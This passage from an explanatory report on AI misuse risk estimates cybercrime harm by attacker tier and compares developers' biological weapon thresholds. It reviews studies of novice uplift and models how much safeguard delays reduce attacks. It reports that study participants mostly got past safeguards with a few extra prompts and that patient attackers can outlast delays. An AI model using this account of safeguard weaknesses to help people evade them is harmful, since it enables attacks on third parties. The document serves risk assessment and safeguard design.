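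Even the 60% success rate is uncertain. With only ten runs, the true rate could be from 26% to 88%, which would put AT3's figure between 8 and 26 billion dollars. Multiplying the step-by-step estimates from Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario gives a success rate of 8.4% instead, which would lower AT3's figure to 2.5 billion dollars. Anterola and colleagues point out this sevenfold disagreement but don't resolve it.

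The ranking also depends on how much AI helps defenders. Anterola and colleagues count no benefit from defenders' AI, although they think it is most advanced against phishing and simple malware. If defenders' AI cancelled a third of the added harm in AT1 and AT2, AT3 would become the largest single class. If it cancelled two-thirds, AT3 would exceed AT1 and AT2 combined.

For AT4 and AT5, the estimates include only the extra attempts that AI brings, and they assume that nearly all of these fail because newcomers make them. They leave out any help AI gives to groups that already attack such targets. If AI made those groups' existing attacks 20% more successful, AT4 and AT5 would add 18 billion dollars of harm, as much as AT3 does in the table. The results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, make such help more plausible than it was in April. A similar improvement in the classes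 below AT4 would add even more, so AT4 and AT5 would add the most harm only if AI helped skilled groups far more than others.

Verified access changes how the attacker tiers rank by harm. Anterola and colleagues assume that 0.1% of AT1's added harm gets past the checks, compared with 0.9% of AT3's and 9% of AT5's. AT3 then accounts for half of the remaining harm. For ordinary filters on a public model, they assume the reverse pattern, with the filters removing 40% of AT1's harm and 55% of AT5's. They cite no evidence for this assumption, and it conflicts with the university contest, where inexperienced users received most of the refusals.

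The most robust conclusion from these estimates is about public access. Even if cybercrime costs only 100 billion dollars a year, public access to such a model adds 13.6 billion dollars of harm a year. For comparison, California's law on advanced AI treats a billion dollars of damage from one incident as a catastrophe. On the central estimate, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the added harm to bring it down to a billion dollars a year.

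A new restriction doesn't necessarily prevent the most harm in the attacker classes that cause the most. Even with a model that never completes the simulated attack, the estimated total is $49.9 billion, because older models already help with phishing and fraud. Withholding a model like Mythos Preview would therefore prevent at most the $18 billion in AT3, and only until somebody else released an equally capable model.

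### Attackers who don't want money

Florêncio and Herley left out attackers who aren't motivated by profit. The most worrying of these want to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon. Very few people want to do this and their attempts almost always fail, but a successful attack could be immensely destructive.

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same multiplication to biology but did not produce an estimate. Researchers can check ransomware estimates against breach reports, but there are practically no successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times to check an estimate against. AI developers therefore use thresholds based on what a model can help someone do.

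The lower threshold concerns known weapons. Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI asks about meaningful help for "novice" actors. Google refers to people with low to medium resources. The upper threshold concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's version covers "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" that could cause far more damage than past catastrophes. OpenAI's covers an expert who develops a dangerous new threat, or a model that does the work without people. Google has no equivalent threshold.

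The known-weapons threshold therefore applies to novices, and the novel-weapons threshold to teams that are as skilled as a professional crew but don't share its motive. Anterola and colleagues place state weapons programmes beyond both thresholds.

Anthropic has treated its leading models as past the known-weapons threshold since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5. Both companies called this a precaution because they lacked firm evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. It also admitted that the threshold's wording, read literally, would cover "many models already", and said it would probably revise the wording.

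OpenAI compares the help a model gives with that of the tools available in 2021. A model can therefore cross the threshold even if an open-weight model offers the same help, so the comparison measures what AI as a whole has added. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a baseline closer to what one company can affect. Its researchers had novices plan a biological attack on paper with either Beam, a model due for release, or the existing Kimi K3. They concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but their sample was small and had one significant outlier, so the study can't rule such help out.

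### Answering questions and working at a bench

Two larger studies of novices seem to contradict each other. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten participants had no science background, and the other 47 had a science background and could program. For each task, participants could use either ordinary web search or a choice of leading models from mid-2025. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

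AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is the increase in the odds of a right answer.) On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with AI outscored experts without it. The models usually scored even higher on their own.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse, because 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This evidence is indirect, since a language model looked for signs of difficulty in participants' written comments. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had put under stricter protection. Still, the result is consistent with the hacking trials, where refusals mostly meant that people needed a few extra prompts.

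*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Their tasks stood in for the work of producing a biological agent. They had safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out which materials to use. Half had web search, and the other half had web search plus leading models without the usual safety classifiers.

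Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the results are consistent with AI multiplying the success rate by anything from a quarter to 2.6. Pooling all the tasks gave a best estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement, but that range also includes no effect. People with AI did get further, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. As in RAND's hacking trial, AI seems to have helped people start more than it helped them finish.

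The two studies measure different things. When a model knows the answer to a written question, the novice only has to copy it down, but in a lab the novice still has to carry out every step correctly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, people with AI placed their first order for materials sooner than the others but chose the right materials about equally often, because the models made mistakes too. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, which makes sense if they mainly needed to see how somebody does the work.

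Time may also matter, since eight weeks gives people without AI a chance to find information that the model supplies in minutes. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, everyone received the key scientific paper, and people without AI scored 58%, compared with 53% for those with it. This result fits the explanation, though the test had flaws, including a missing section of the instructions.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) separates uplift in knowledge from uplift in practical skill. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried a common, harmless procedure, five of them with help from AI. Three of the five with AI completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour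 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. In an early version of the study, the AI repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

All of these results come from models of mid-2025 or earlier. In hacking, agents went from knowing how to attack to carrying out attacks within months, because they can type the commands themselves. They can't do a novice's bench work, though Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation is weakening that barrier. The laboratory trial also shows roughly how much harm safeguards could have prevented, since its models ran without classifiers. That was probably not much in mid-2025, but it grows with every model that helps novices finish the work.

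### How long a novice keeps trying

Clymer and colleagues offer a way to estimate what safeguards are worth once a model does give novices real help. Their formula for converting extra requests into extra days is one part of a larger calculation, in which the expected yearly harm is

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from a success, $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ is the distribution of time novices are willing to spend. The developer calculates $R$ without the model, with an unguarded model and with a guarded one. The harm that the guarded model adds is its $R$ minus the $R$ without the model.

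Experts estimate all the inputs except the delay that safeguards cause. The developer measures this delay by paying skilled people to get around the safeguards with the resources a novice would have. A separate team works out how long it takes to replace a banned account.

This example uses invented numbers. Ten novices a year make a serious attempt, which Clymer and colleagues define as one that lasts more than two weeks. After those two weeks, novices give up at a steady rate and last another 60 days on average, so the share still trying after $t$ more days is $e^{-t/60}$. The remaining work takes 240 days without AI and 60 with an unguarded model, and safeguards add 90 days of finding jailbreaks and replacing accounts. Anyone who finishes has a 2% chance of success.

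| | Days needed | Novices who last that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 240 | 1.8% | 0.004 |
| Unguarded model | 60 | 36.8% | 0.074 |
| Guarded model | 150 | 8.2% | 0.016 |

Without safeguards, the model makes a successful attack 20 times as likely, or about one every 14 years instead of one every 270. Safeguards reduce this to about one every 61 years, which removes 82% of the harm the model would otherwise add, although a patient enough attacker can beat any of them.

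The weak point is the guess about how long novices keep trying, especially the most patient ones. Suppose that 95% of novices give up after a month on average and 5% after a year. The 90-day delay then prevents 77% of the successes that an unguarded model would allow, and the patient 5% account for 84% of the remaining successes. An expert who assumed an average of a month for everyone would expect the delay to prevent 95%.

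### What a delay is worth

With a steady rate of giving up, the share of successes that a delay prevents depends only on its length and on the attackers' average patience. For a delay of 90 days:

| Average time before giving up | Successes prevented |
|---|---|
| One month | 95% |
| Two months | 78% |
| One year | 22% |
| Three years | 8% |

A criminal business does not depend on completing any single attack. A ransomware crew that loses 90 days goes back to work on day 91, and if it stays in business for three years, it loses about 8% of its attacks. Few crews would lose close to 90 days, and they can spread any loss over many victims, whereas a person planning a single attack bears all of it.

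Delay also gives other people time to act. Clymer and colleagues simulated the publication of a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard at once. With their example inputs, risk took three months to exceed the company's chosen limit, because attempts to cause harm take so long, so a company that fixed the problem within a month would be in time. Cybercrime doesn't allow that much time, because some break-ins take only hours.

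The number of requests an attack needs also matters. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can use no more than about three dangerous answers a day, because other work takes up the rest of the day. If the company closes a jailbreak within 24 hours, the novice gets at most about three of the dozens of answers an attempt needs. A criminal with a coding agent may be able to finish a break-in in that time. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument fails for harm that takes only a few days or a few requests.

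Safeguards also work better against rare attacks. If only a handful of people a year make a serious attempt, a company can have staff read the worst conversations and report the users to the police. Anterola and colleagues' baseline includes 80 million attempts a year at phishing and account theft alone, too many for any company to investigate one by one.

All of this assumes that the novice has no better alternative to the safeguarded model. An open-weight model with the same knowledge and no working safeguards would cut the 150 days back to 60. Even without such a model, the expert teams covered by the novel-weapons threshold are harder to delay. A 90-day delay would stop few attempts by a funded team that plans in years, so a company worried about those teams has to rely more on keeping them from getting the model.
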